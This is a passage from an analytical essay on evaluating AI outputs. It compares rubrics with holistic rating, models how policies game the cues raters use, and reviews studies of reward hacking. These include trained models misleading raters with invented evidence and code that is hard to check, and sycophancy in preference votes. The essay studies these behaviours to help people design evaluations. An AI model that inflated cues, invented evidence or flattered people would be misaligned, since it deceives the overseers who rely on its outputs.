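AI outputs can contain such facts too. An answer might meet every criterion in a medical rubric yet recommend a drug that the patient has said they are allergic to. A program might pass every test but delete the user's files. Whoever wrote the rubric could have added a line about either fault, but only if they had thought of it.

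Other faults lie in a combination of features. Two sentences might each give a safe dose of the same medicine while the answer as a whole tells the patient to take both. A weighted sum of verdicts on the individual sentences can't detect this, whatever the weights. A rubric can include conditional criteria, such as "if the answer mentions a dose twice, the two must agree", but as the number of features grows, the possible combinations soon become too many to list.

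In the lens model, all these advantages appear in C. To do better than a formula with her own average weights, Anna would need a C above 0.67, because the second term of the equation adds only 0.48 × C to her achievement of 0.48. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.05. The average was 0.13 where people had to find or assess the cues themselves, as someone judging an open-ended answer does, and 0.03 where researchers supplied the cues. These averages are probably somewhat too low, because Karelaia and Hogarth counted C as 0 when an experiment did not report it, but they are still far below 0.67.

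A better objection is that correlation is the wrong measure for rare disasters. If one answer in 500 contains a fatal recommendation, the scores of a rater who catches it will correlate with true quality almost as well as the scores of one who doesn't. The studies of hiring and admissions provide little evidence about such cases, and a developer may care about them more than about all the rest.

In one of the 25 samples that Kuncel and colleagues list, the experts beat the formula. Faculty ratings of 38 students correlated 0.74 with later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula. The faculty had also seen a measure of earlier achievement that the formula left out. With so few students the result may be luck, but it fits the idea that experts do best when they have information that the formula doesn't use.

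This suggests letting raters overrule a rubric when they can name a decisive fact, but not just because the total score feels wrong. Overruling it on feeling alone would bring back the case-by-case adjustments that made the experts less accurate.

### Graded writing and translation

Hiring studies can check a prediction against what the applicant later did. Writing often has no later outcome to check against, so researchers usually measure whether raters agree with each other. But raters can agree more without being more accurate. Two raters like Ben would agree perfectly, while two like Anna, who are just as accurate, would have a correlation of only 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) if their lapses were unrelated. Averaging the ratings of four Annas would raise achievement from 0.48 to 0.67 because their lapses would partly cancel, whereas averaging any number of Bens would leave it at 0.48.

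Teachers grade essays in both ways. Holistic scoring gives one mark for the whole essay, while analytic scoring gives separate marks for qualities such as content and organisation. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that human raters of students' written answers in economics and medicine often agreed more about the overall score than about single criteria, though in economics agreement on the overall score stayed below 0.80. One likely reason is that disagreements over details partly cancel in an overall mark. The paper also warns that a grader can match human raters without being right, since a more accurate grader would agree with them less.

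The best comparison of the two formats comes from translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rate human and machine translations of news. One group of six scored each segment's overall quality from 0 to 6. A separate group of six marked each error, and a formula turned the errors into a score, where 0 was perfect. A major error added 5 points, most minor ones added 1, and a hopelessly garbled segment scored 25.

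The two methods ranked the translation systems in mostly the same order, and both put all the human translations above all the machine ones. They agreed much less on individual segments, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. A developer who wants to know which of ten systems is best could therefore use either method. The choice matters more when a developer trains a model on the score of each output, because the two methods would often reward different outputs.

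Who did the rating mattered more than the rating format. When crowd workers used the same 0-to-6 scale for translations from Chinese, they ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten. Freitag and colleagues treat the error-based scores as the correct ones, so their results can't show that listing errors is more accurate than an overall score from the same kind of professional. Listing errors may still be more consistent. According to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), raters who marked errors agreed with each other significantly better than raters who used single scales.

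Counting only major errors, or only accuracy errors, also gave almost the same ranking as the full formula. The other categories hardly affected which system won, much as weaker cues hardly matter when one cue dominates.

Judging a text in parts can also improve agreement between raters. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of rating whether summaries of stories and scientific articles were faithful to the original. Some raters scored each summary as a whole, and others judged each clause as faithful or not, with the share of faithful clauses as the score. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between raters was 14.0 points for whole-summary scores and 7.8 for clause-based scores. Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order.

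A smaller spread doesn't prove that the scores are better, since raters who gave every summary 90 would have no spread. Weighting every clause equally is also crude, because one false clause may ruin a summary while another hardly matters.

### How far physicians agree on a rubric

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions, is one of the largest rubrics written for AI outputs. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points and is marked as met or not met. A judge model normally does the marking, but physicians also graded a large set of answers so that OpenAI could check the judge model against their grades.

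In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these human grades across 34 criteria. Each case was one answer graded on one criterion, usually by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

The agreement is weaker than it sounds because 77% of the grades were "met". Two physicians who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on about 35% of cases. The real physicians avoided only a little over a third of that disagreement, even though someone had already reduced the question to a single yes or no.

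Most of the variation in grades, 81.8%, depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians, such as how strictly they graded, accounted for only 2.4%. Whether physicians disagreed also depended little on which criterion they were applying, so rewriting the criteria would probably help only a little.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguous. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases in which medicine itself had no clear answer, about the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

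The physicians may contradict themselves from one day to the next, as Anna does, or they may hold stable but different views. We can't tell which, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time. If physicians are as inconsistent when they grade AI answers, adding more physicians would help more than adding criteria.

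Agreement can be even lower. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three raters used the same rubrics to score work that participants had done with AI models, and the raters' scores had an average correlation of about 0.30.

Writing the rubric takes judgement too. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote rubrics for the same business questions, using the same case materials and reference solutions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, but any two experts' rubrics differed by 3.6 criteria on average. Two experts' scores fell within ten percentage points of each other less than half the time. When a company gives all its raters one rubric, the ratings no longer show this disagreement because every rater is applying one author's view.

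Raters who give different scores may still rank models in the same order. In *FinTrace* (2026), a study of AI agents doing financial tasks, two raters each combined completeness, clarity and numerical accuracy into a single score from 1 to 5. They weighed these qualities differently, and their average scores for a model differed by up to 0.8 points, but their rankings of the models were the same.

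### Rating the same answers in two ways

A direct test of rubrics against holistic judgement would have the same people rate the same AI outputs both ways, then compare each set of ratings with an independent measure of quality. The closest experiment, in *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), lacks the independent measure and compares ratings of whole answers with ratings of sentences, not rubric scores with overall verdicts.

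Six physicians rated answers to 100 questions from real patients. Each question had one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Each rater judged their share of the answers twice, once as a whole and once sentence by sentence, with up to six sentences per answer. Both times, they scored whether the text was correct, whether it was relevant, and whether it told the patient about risks. The figures below show agreement between raters, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

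| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Telling the patient about risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that a rater can check a fact within one sentence, whereas relevance depends on how the sentences fit together. The risk figures are less certain, because agreement fell to 0.27, barely above the figure for whole answers, when the researchers instead counted an answer as adequate if any one sentence mentioned a risk. A rater can notice a missing warning only by thinking of what the answer should have contained, and neither method made that easy.

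The two methods also ranked the answers differently. When raters judged each answer as a whole, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness, GPT-4's 0.92 and Llama's 0.93. When raters judged sentence by sentence, the scores were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.93. The physicians' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues think raters may have mistaken length for substance. That is plausible, because a team of doctors had curated those answers and few of them should have been wrong. But a rater might also reasonably mark down an answer for leaving out something important, which checking individual sentences would not reveal.

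In a survey afterwards, the raters said that judging by sentence let them rate more accurately but was harder when context mattered. Yet the confidence they reported while rating was about the same, at 3.37 out of 5 for whole answers and 3.40 for sentences. Rating by sentence took about 460 seconds per answer, compared with 240 for whole answers, but rating three sentences per answer gave nearly the same results as rating six.

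*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing a rubric with an overall verdict. To test how well judge models could stand in for experts, it had researchers with PhD-level expertise score how well answers to scholarly questions covered each rubric item and say which of two answers they preferred. A judge model that simply chose the better answer agreed with the experts 71% of the time, and one that added rubric scores to its direct verdict agreed 74% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 84% of the time. The rubric therefore added something the model's overall impression had missed, but most of the gap between the model and the experts remained.

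## What gaming does to a cue: a worked model

A rule based on a cue works only while the cue is linked to quality, and using the rule can break that link. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, trace this idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them "for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

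*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school might want to count books when it chooses pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who knew about the rule could fill an attic with books nobody reads.

A developer can use a small model to work out, given some assumptions, how much information a cue will lose to gaming and whether raters should then use one cue or several. Neither follows from Goodhart's law alone. The model below is invented, and its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple rather than drawn from data.

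### One cue that a policy can fake

A policy writes many outputs, whose true quality q has a variance of 1. The rater can't see q. She sees a cue, such as how specific the answer is, which equals q plus some noise e, also with a variance of 1. The policy can inflate the cue by an amount a, for instance by inventing figures, so the rater sees

$$x = q + e + a$$

The policy incurs a penalty of a²/(2g) for inflating the cue by a units, where g is the ease of faking. The penalty could represent the risk of getting caught or, in training, the penalty developers impose when a policy drifts too far from the original model. Because a is squared, the second unit of inflation adds three times as much to the penalty as the first.

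If each point on the cue earns a reward of w, the policy chooses a to maximise

$$w(q + e + a) - \frac{a^2}{2g}$$

A little more inflation adds w per unit to the policy's payoff and subtracts a/g per unit. The policy stops inflating where the two are equal, at a = gw. Trial and error in training could bring a real policy close to this level without any such calculation.

Suppose first that faking is equally easy for every output. Every output's cue score then rises by the same amount, and the outputs stay in the same order. A rater who used to accept scores of 6 must now require 6 + gw, but the cue's correlation with quality is still 0.71.

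Faking is probably easier for some outputs, though. A policy can invent a plausible statistic about publishing more easily than a line from a poem that the rater has in front of her. Let g be unrelated to quality and have a variance of 2, and let w be 1. The cue's variance is now 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and its correlation with quality falls to 0.50. The rater can still subtract the average inflation, but she can't tell which outputs are inflated more.

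Both figures come from one formula, in which N is the variance of everything in the score other than quality:

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + N}}$$

N was 1 without gaming and is 3 with it.

Frankel and Kartik use almost the same model, without the noise e, and also conclude that the cue loses information because some people game more than others, not because everyone games. They add an exception for scores with a maximum. If gaming adds 4 points to every output on a scale from 0 to 10, all those that deserved 6 or more end up at 10, and the rater can no longer tell them apart.

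The effect of gaming also depends on whether it inflates good or bad outputs more. If g has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the cue's correlation with quality is 0.73, slightly higher than without gaming, because the inflation goes mostly to outputs that deserve a high score. If g's correlation with quality is −0.5, the cue's falls to 0.18. Frankel and Kartik think the correlation could be positive for students, since well-prepared ones may also have better help practising for tests, and negative for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also sell worse products. A language model might resemble the sellers, because inventing evidence would help its score more when it has no real evidence.

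In the extreme case, inflation exactly offsets missing quality, so that a = c − q for some constant c. The rater then sees only c + e, and the cue carries no information about quality. A pass mark can have a similar effect, because a policy that gains nothing from exceeding the mark has an incentive to inflate each weak output just enough to reach it.

### One cue, two cues or a coin toss

The model can also include a second cue that is just as informative as the first, with noise and ease of faking unrelated to the first cue's. The developer could announce a single cue, have raters average the two, or toss a coin after the policy has written each output and have the rater judge it only by the cue that comes up.

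With one announced cue, N is 3, as before.

With the average, each cue has a weight of ½, so the policy inflates each by only g/2. Averaging halves this again, so gaming adds (g₁ + g₂)/4 to the score, a term with variance (2 + 2)/16 = 0.25. The ordinary noise partly cancels and has a variance of 0.5. But a person who combines two cues in her head makes mistakes, which add variance u, so the total is 0.75 + u.

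With the coin toss, each cue counts half the time, so the policy again inflates each by g/2. The rater judges by only one cue. The inflation has a variance of 2/4 = 0.5 and the noise a variance of 1, for a total of 1.5.

| Scheme | N without gaming | N with gaming | Correlation without gaming, if u = 1 | Correlation with gaming, if u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One announced cue | 1 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
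| Average of two cues | 0.5 + u | 0.75 + u | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Coin toss between two | 1 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

When u is between 0.5 and 2.25, one announced cue is better than the average of two if there is no gaming, but worse if there is gaming. An experiment on liars who don't know the rule could therefore correctly find that one cue is better, but a company that used this finding to train a model could still get worse ratings.

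A u in that range is realistic. In Karelaia and Hogarth's review of judgement tasks, people's average consistency was 0.80, so about 36% of the variance in their verdicts did not come from their own weighting of the cues. That would make u about 0.84 for a rater averaging two cues without gaming. The figure is rough, partly because the model assumes that a rater who judges one cue makes no mistakes.

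The coin toss looks attractive here only because of u. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, analyses a more general model with any number of cues and proves that random weighted sums can't do better than the best fixed ones. This is consistent with the illustration, where the average has an N of 0.75 if u is 0, half that of the coin toss. A developer can get close to this case by having raters score each cue separately and a computer average the scores.

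### Which assumptions matter

The average of the two cues can beat one announced cue even if each output is exactly as easy to fake on one cue as on the other. The average then has an N of 1 + u, instead of 0.75 + u when the cues are independently fakeable, and it still does better than one announced cue whenever u is below 2. Most of the benefit comes from giving each cue a smaller weight, so that the policy gains less by inflating it.

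The size of the reward matters more. If the reward for high scores doubles, the policy inflates twice as much under every scheme. N rises from 3 to 9 for one announced cue, from 1.5 to 3 for the coin toss, and from 0.75 + u to 1.5 + u for the average.

The result also depends on having another good cue. Suppose the new cue has a noise variance of 4, so its correlation with quality is 0.45 even without gaming. The coin toss then has an N of 3 with gaming, no better than announcing the good cue. If the new cue is worse still, the developer should prefer the announced cue to the coin toss, even though the policy will game it. The need for another good cue is a serious limitation in lie detection, where most cues are almost worthless.

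Finally, the illustration assumes that inflating one cue doesn't make it harder to inflate the other, and that gaming doesn't change quality. Economists have studied what happens when either assumption fails.

### Raising the pass mark

Hardt and colleagues study a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting, and a "Contestant", who sees the rule and can change what the Jury sees, at a cost. The Jury wants to judge the Contestant as he was before the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more to him than rejection, so he makes the change only if it costs less than 2.

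For example, suppose each extra point of detail takes one unit of effort and the Jury wants to accept only statements whose original score was above 6. If it sets the pass mark at 6, everyone who started above 4 will add enough detail to pass. If it sets the mark at 8, only those who started above 6 will do so. Moving the cut-off is therefore enough to prevent mistakes if everyone is willing to pad. However, an honest writer who deserves a 7 and refuses to pad her statement now fails.

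For costs of this kind, which have one part that depends on where the Contestant starts and another that depends on where the Contestant ends up, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn from examples a rule as close to the best possible as the Jury likes. They tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It classified reviews more accurately than a standard method, even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of spammers' costs was partly wrong.

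When the cost function for faking can take any form, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that even a rule that no small change can improve is hard to find in general. A developer who doesn't know the policy's cost function therefore can't count on being able to calculate the right pass mark.

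### Giving a cue less weight than it seems to deserve

A developer might respond to gaming by measuring the cue again and lowering its weight to match how informative it now is. The policy would then game it less, so she would measure again, and so on until the weight stopped changing. Frankel and Kartik show that she should give the cue less weight than its informativeness seems to justify.

They take a case in which quality and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. If the cue has a weight of β, and the designer corrects for average inflation, the expected squared error of her ratings is

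$$(1 - \beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The (1 − β)² is the cost of responding too little to real differences in quality, and β⁴ is the cost of gaming.

| How the designer chooses the weight | Weight | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes nobody will game the cue | 1 | 1.00 |
| Measures again until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the cue | 0 | 1.00 |

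A designer who expects no gaming does as badly as one who ignores the cue. Measuring again brings most of the improvement, and commitment adds a little more.

Commitment is hard to keep up, though, because once the weight is 0.59, the policy games the cue less and the new data suggest a weight of 0.74. A designer who acts on those data will drift back to 0.68. Fixed instructions may have an advantage over holistic judgement here, because they stop raters from trusting a cue more when they notice it has become informative, as they naturally would.

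*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to AI by treating reward model design as a game in which the designer moves first and the language model responds. The researchers added the resulting reward models to methods that steer a language model while it writes, and reported consistent improvements.

When there are several cues, Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most for those that are easiest to manipulate. For instance, a credit score should rely relatively more on how long someone has had credit and less on how much of it they are using now. Ball finds that the best score gives some cues less weight than they seem to deserve and others more, so that it stays right on average. A cue loses more weight when people differ more in how easily they can distort it. He cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which a rule designed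 to account for manipulation outperformed one trained without considering it.

This advice depends on what the designer values. A college may want students who are good at preparing for tests, since that skill can help them later. In the example above, Frankel and Kartik's formula implies that if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer values, she should give the measure more weight than the data suggest, not less. A language model's skill at finding relevant details, though not at inventing them, might similarly count in its favour.

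### Work that nobody measures

The illustration treats quality as fixed, but a policy that learns to produce impressive figures may learn less about checking them. Suppose g is 2 for every output and each unit of inflation lowers quality by half a unit. The policy now gains only half a point for each unit of inflation, so it chooses a = 1. Every output loses half a point of quality but scores half a point higher. The cue's correlation with quality is still 0.71, so a developer who monitored only that correlation would see nothing wrong.

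*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard theory of this problem. Its main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests don't measure.

When measurement error imposes no cost, their formula for the best reward on the measured task can be written as

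$$\text{reward} = B_1 - B_2 \times k$$

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is how much effort the unmeasured task loses when the measured one gains a unit. If both tasks are equally valuable and an extra hour on tests takes half an hour from everything else, the reward should be half of what the measured work is worth. If it takes a full hour, the reward should be zero. k can also be negative. If looking for sources leads a writer to check her conclusions too, the reward for finding sources should be larger than what the sources alone are worth.

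Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract can include no incentive at all. In their example, a client can measure whether a home builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful or gives helpful advice. If the job is worthless without that unmeasured effort, and the builder can freely shift attention between the two, any bonus for speed will lead the builder to focus only on speed. The client should therefore pay a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. A fixed price works only because the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Similarly, an AI developer can leave the cue out of the reward when the existing model already does fairly good work.

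*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this theory to AI models. It defines a "distortion index" for each aspect of quality, which compares the weight the model effectively gives that aspect with the weight the developer gives it. If the model's behaviour depends 80% on the evaluation and 20% on the developer's real aims, an aspect that the evaluation rewards twice as much as it should has an index of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.8, and one that the evaluation misses has an index of 0.2. Wang and Huang suggest that flattery and padding have high indexes because evaluations reward pleasing and long answers too much.

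They prove that any model that responds to an incomplete evaluation will put too little effort into what the evaluation misses, and they call reward hacking inevitable for this reason. But the proof doesn't show that the shortfall is large. If only 10% of the model's behaviour depended on the evaluation, the same two indexes would be 1.1 and 0.9. The proof also assumes that effort on one aspect never improves another, so it doesn't cover a writer who checks her conclusions while looking for sources.

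They expect the problem to get worse for AI agents that use many tools, because the evaluator must check how the tools work together as well as how the agent uses each one. If every pair can interact, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 20 give 210. Developers can directly calculate what a reward model rewards, but they would have to estimate what human raters reward from the raters' verdicts.

### Keeping the rule secret

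The coin toss is a mild form of secrecy, which is an old remedy for gaming. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study everything if they couldn't know which part an examination would cover. In 2004 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood recommended more randomness in assessing English hospitals, which had been gaming a published list of targets.

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) worked out when this helps. In their model, a worker has two tasks and only he knows which one he finds easier. If the employer announces equal rewards, he puts all his effort into the easier task. The employer can instead let chance decide, after the work is done, which task earns more. A worker who dislikes risk will then divide his effort more evenly, so that his pay depends less on chance.

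A secret rule beats an open one only if the worker knows something about the tasks that the employer doesn't, the worker dislikes risk strongly enough, and the employer needs a balance between the tasks. Otherwise the employer does better with an open rule, because a secret one means paying the worker extra for bearing the risk.

Developers normally train a policy to maximise its average reward, so it has no reason to insure itself in this way. In the illustration, the policy inflates each cue by g/2 whether the developer tosses a coin or openly gives each cue half the weight, so keeping the choice of cue secret doesn't reduce gaming any further. The coin toss reduces gaming only because each cue separately gets harder to inflate the more the policy inflates it. If the policy could freely shift effort between the cues, it would put all of it into the one that is easier to fake, as Ederer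 and colleagues' worker does when he doesn't mind risk.

A cue may not stay secret, either. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information about a rule can leak, and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. A policy under training is exposed to a great many such decisions, so keeping a fixed cue secret may give little protection. Tossing a coin for each output is safer, since knowing that the developer tosses a coin doesn't reveal how it will land.

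### Pushing harder on the same cue

Correlation describes how well a cue works across all outputs, but developers select or train on the outputs with the highest scores. If everything in the illustration follows a normal curve, outputs that score 3 standard deviations above the mean average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean in quality without gaming, and 1.5 with it. Choosing higher-scoring outputs therefore still raises quality when the cue is gamed, but by less.

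That might not hold if a few outputs are extraordinarily easy to fake, because those outputs will get most of the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

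Their proof assumes that the gap is unrelated to the goal, which is doubtful if bad answers contain more invention. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and find that, when extreme values of both the goal and the gap are rare, a relationship between the two doesn't change the kind of effect optimisation has. But the relationship can still change how informative a cue is to the rater, as the correlations of 0.73 and 0.18 show.

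The illustration may also understate how quickly the damage grows. Its gaming term rises with the square of the reward, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the effect of training on an imperfect reward model increases exponentially as developers relax the penalty for drifting from the original model. So a cue that works well under light training may fail badly under heavier training, even if the raters and their instructions stay the same.

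## How models learn what pleases holistic raters

In the worked model, the policy's behaviour was based on the value of each point on the cue. A developer who lets raters judge holistically publishes no such figure, but a policy can still learn what raters like without a written rule. Each verdict contains a little information about the rater's preferences, and a reward model learns from thousands of verdicts.

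### From votes to habits

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, one of which contains an invented statistic. The raters are inconsistent, but overall they choose the answer with the statistic 55% of the time. The formula that converts votes to rewards then adds ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, to the reward for including the statistic.

If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, the best a policy can do is to make the probability of each output y proportional to

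$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the original model's probability of writing y and r is the reward. If the original model invents a statistic in 10% of its answers and β is 0.1, the fully trained policy will do so in 45% of them. If β is 0.05, it will do so in 86%. The raters' preference was only slightly stronger than a coin toss, and they may not have known they had it.

Disagreement between raters gives little protection, because opposite tastes cancel out over many votes and shared habits don't.

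A policy can even learn a feature that raters don't care about. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a proof by Shapira and colleagues that, to a first approximation, training makes a model more agreeable if the original model's agreeable answers get a higher average reward than its other answers. Agreeable answers could get higher rewards because raters enjoy agreement, or because users are usually right, so raters who want correct answers mostly choose agreeable ones.

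### Profiles that seemed more human than real ones

A model can learn to please raters even when they barely agree with each other and do no better than chance. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) ran six experiments that asked 4,600 people whether a person or an AI had written short profiles of the kind found on Airbnb, a dating site and a site for freelancers. Real users had written some of the profiles, and GPT-2 or GPT-3, further trained on real profiles, had written the rest.

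In the three main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor feedback on whether each verdict was right helped. Yet their verdicts agreed slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). Since the verdicts were almost unrelated to the truth, the agreement must have come mostly from shared mistakes. The researchers identified which features correlated with people's verdicts and which correlated with the real source.

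| Feature of the profile | Change in odds that people suspected AI | Change in odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | +11% | +23% |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical mistakes | +5% | −15% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| Words about family | −9% | no clear link |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | no clear link |

People were right about nonsense and repetition, but gave them far too little weight. They interpreted several other cues backwards, and trusted mentions of family for no good reason.

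A separate group of 1,300 people marked which profiles were nonsensical or repetitive. The researchers counted a profile as AI-written if at least one of its two or three readers had marked it for either fault. This rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people who judged directly whether a profile was AI-written. As with detail in lie detection, people were more useful when they reported what they could see and a formula made the final judgement. The comparison favours the rule somewhat, because the rule combines several readers' answers and the researchers devised it after seeing how the two kinds of profile differed.

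Next, the researchers trained classifiers to predict people's verdicts, but the accuracy was only about 58%. Even weak predictions are useful, though, to a writer who can produce any number of drafts and choose among them. The researchers had the models write a large number of new profiles, kept the 20% that the classifiers rated most likely to pass as human, and showed a sample of these to new participants. People took the selected profiles for human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for unselected AI profiles and 51.7% for profiles written by humans.

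GPT-2 and GPT-3 are very old models, and current models seldom write nonsense, so the 58.8% rule may be worthless today. The participants were also ordinary people who typically spent 14 seconds on a profile, and practised readers of AI text may do much better. But the lesson about learning from raters doesn't depend on the models being old. Picking from finished drafts, without training a policy on the verdicts, was enough to make AI text seem more human than text written by people.

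### Wrong answers that convince

Wen and colleagues went further by training the policy itself, in three separate set-ups. The first two were for question answering, one with a reward model based on Arena votes and the other with a reward model based on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. In the third, the policy wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed two simple tests.

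The 35 people who rated answers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to read a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument, and they could consult the passage. The ten people who rated programs were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

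| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Answers, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the questions were the same and only the wrong answers had changed.

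People rating answers used their full three minutes both times, and people rating programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Most raters became less accurate (between 71% and 90%, depending on the set-up), so the result didn't come from a few gullible people either.

Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, it defended one answer throughout. It invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more relevant. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them hard to read and had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but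 only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set, but raters could easily find its error.

### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues present their procedure as standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the question-answering set-ups, the reward models didn't receive the passage, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy received the passage cut to roughly a tenth of its usual length. In a check by Chandna and colleagues, GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. If the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can teach the policy little except how to persuade.

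Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Arena votes, but gave both models the whole passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found almost no gain. When they kept the newer model but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance. They say reward hacking had disappeared even then, because accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. But a reward that rises while accuracy stays flat is also a form of gaming, though milder than when accuracy falls.

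Wen and colleagues argued that it was realistic for the reward models to lack the passage, because raters in a hurry can't check long texts either. That is a fair point about many rating jobs, but their own raters had the passage, and the original paper didn't mention that the reward models lacked it.

The programming set-up had milder problems. Training cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

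The critique doesn't overturn the finding that paid raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But the size of the effect in the original study is probably a poor guide to ordinary training. Training favoured persuasion when the policy had no way of being right, but not in the one set-up where the policy had the text and the reward model could check the answer against it.

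### What raters' votes reward

Recent studies of human votes mostly find that raters' preference for agreeable answers is weaker than the word "flattery" suggests and varies a good deal between groups. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how far the answers in three large collections of votes endorsed the user's claims. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

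| Who voted | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers for Anthropic | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| The public, on Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| People in five countries, for a study of diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, as one would hope. The 23.4 figure is worrying. On Arena, the voter is usually the person who made the claim, and people may be poor judges of a reply that tells them they are wrong. Even the harmless part of the preference can cause trouble, because a reward model may learn that agreement is good without learning when it is appropriate.

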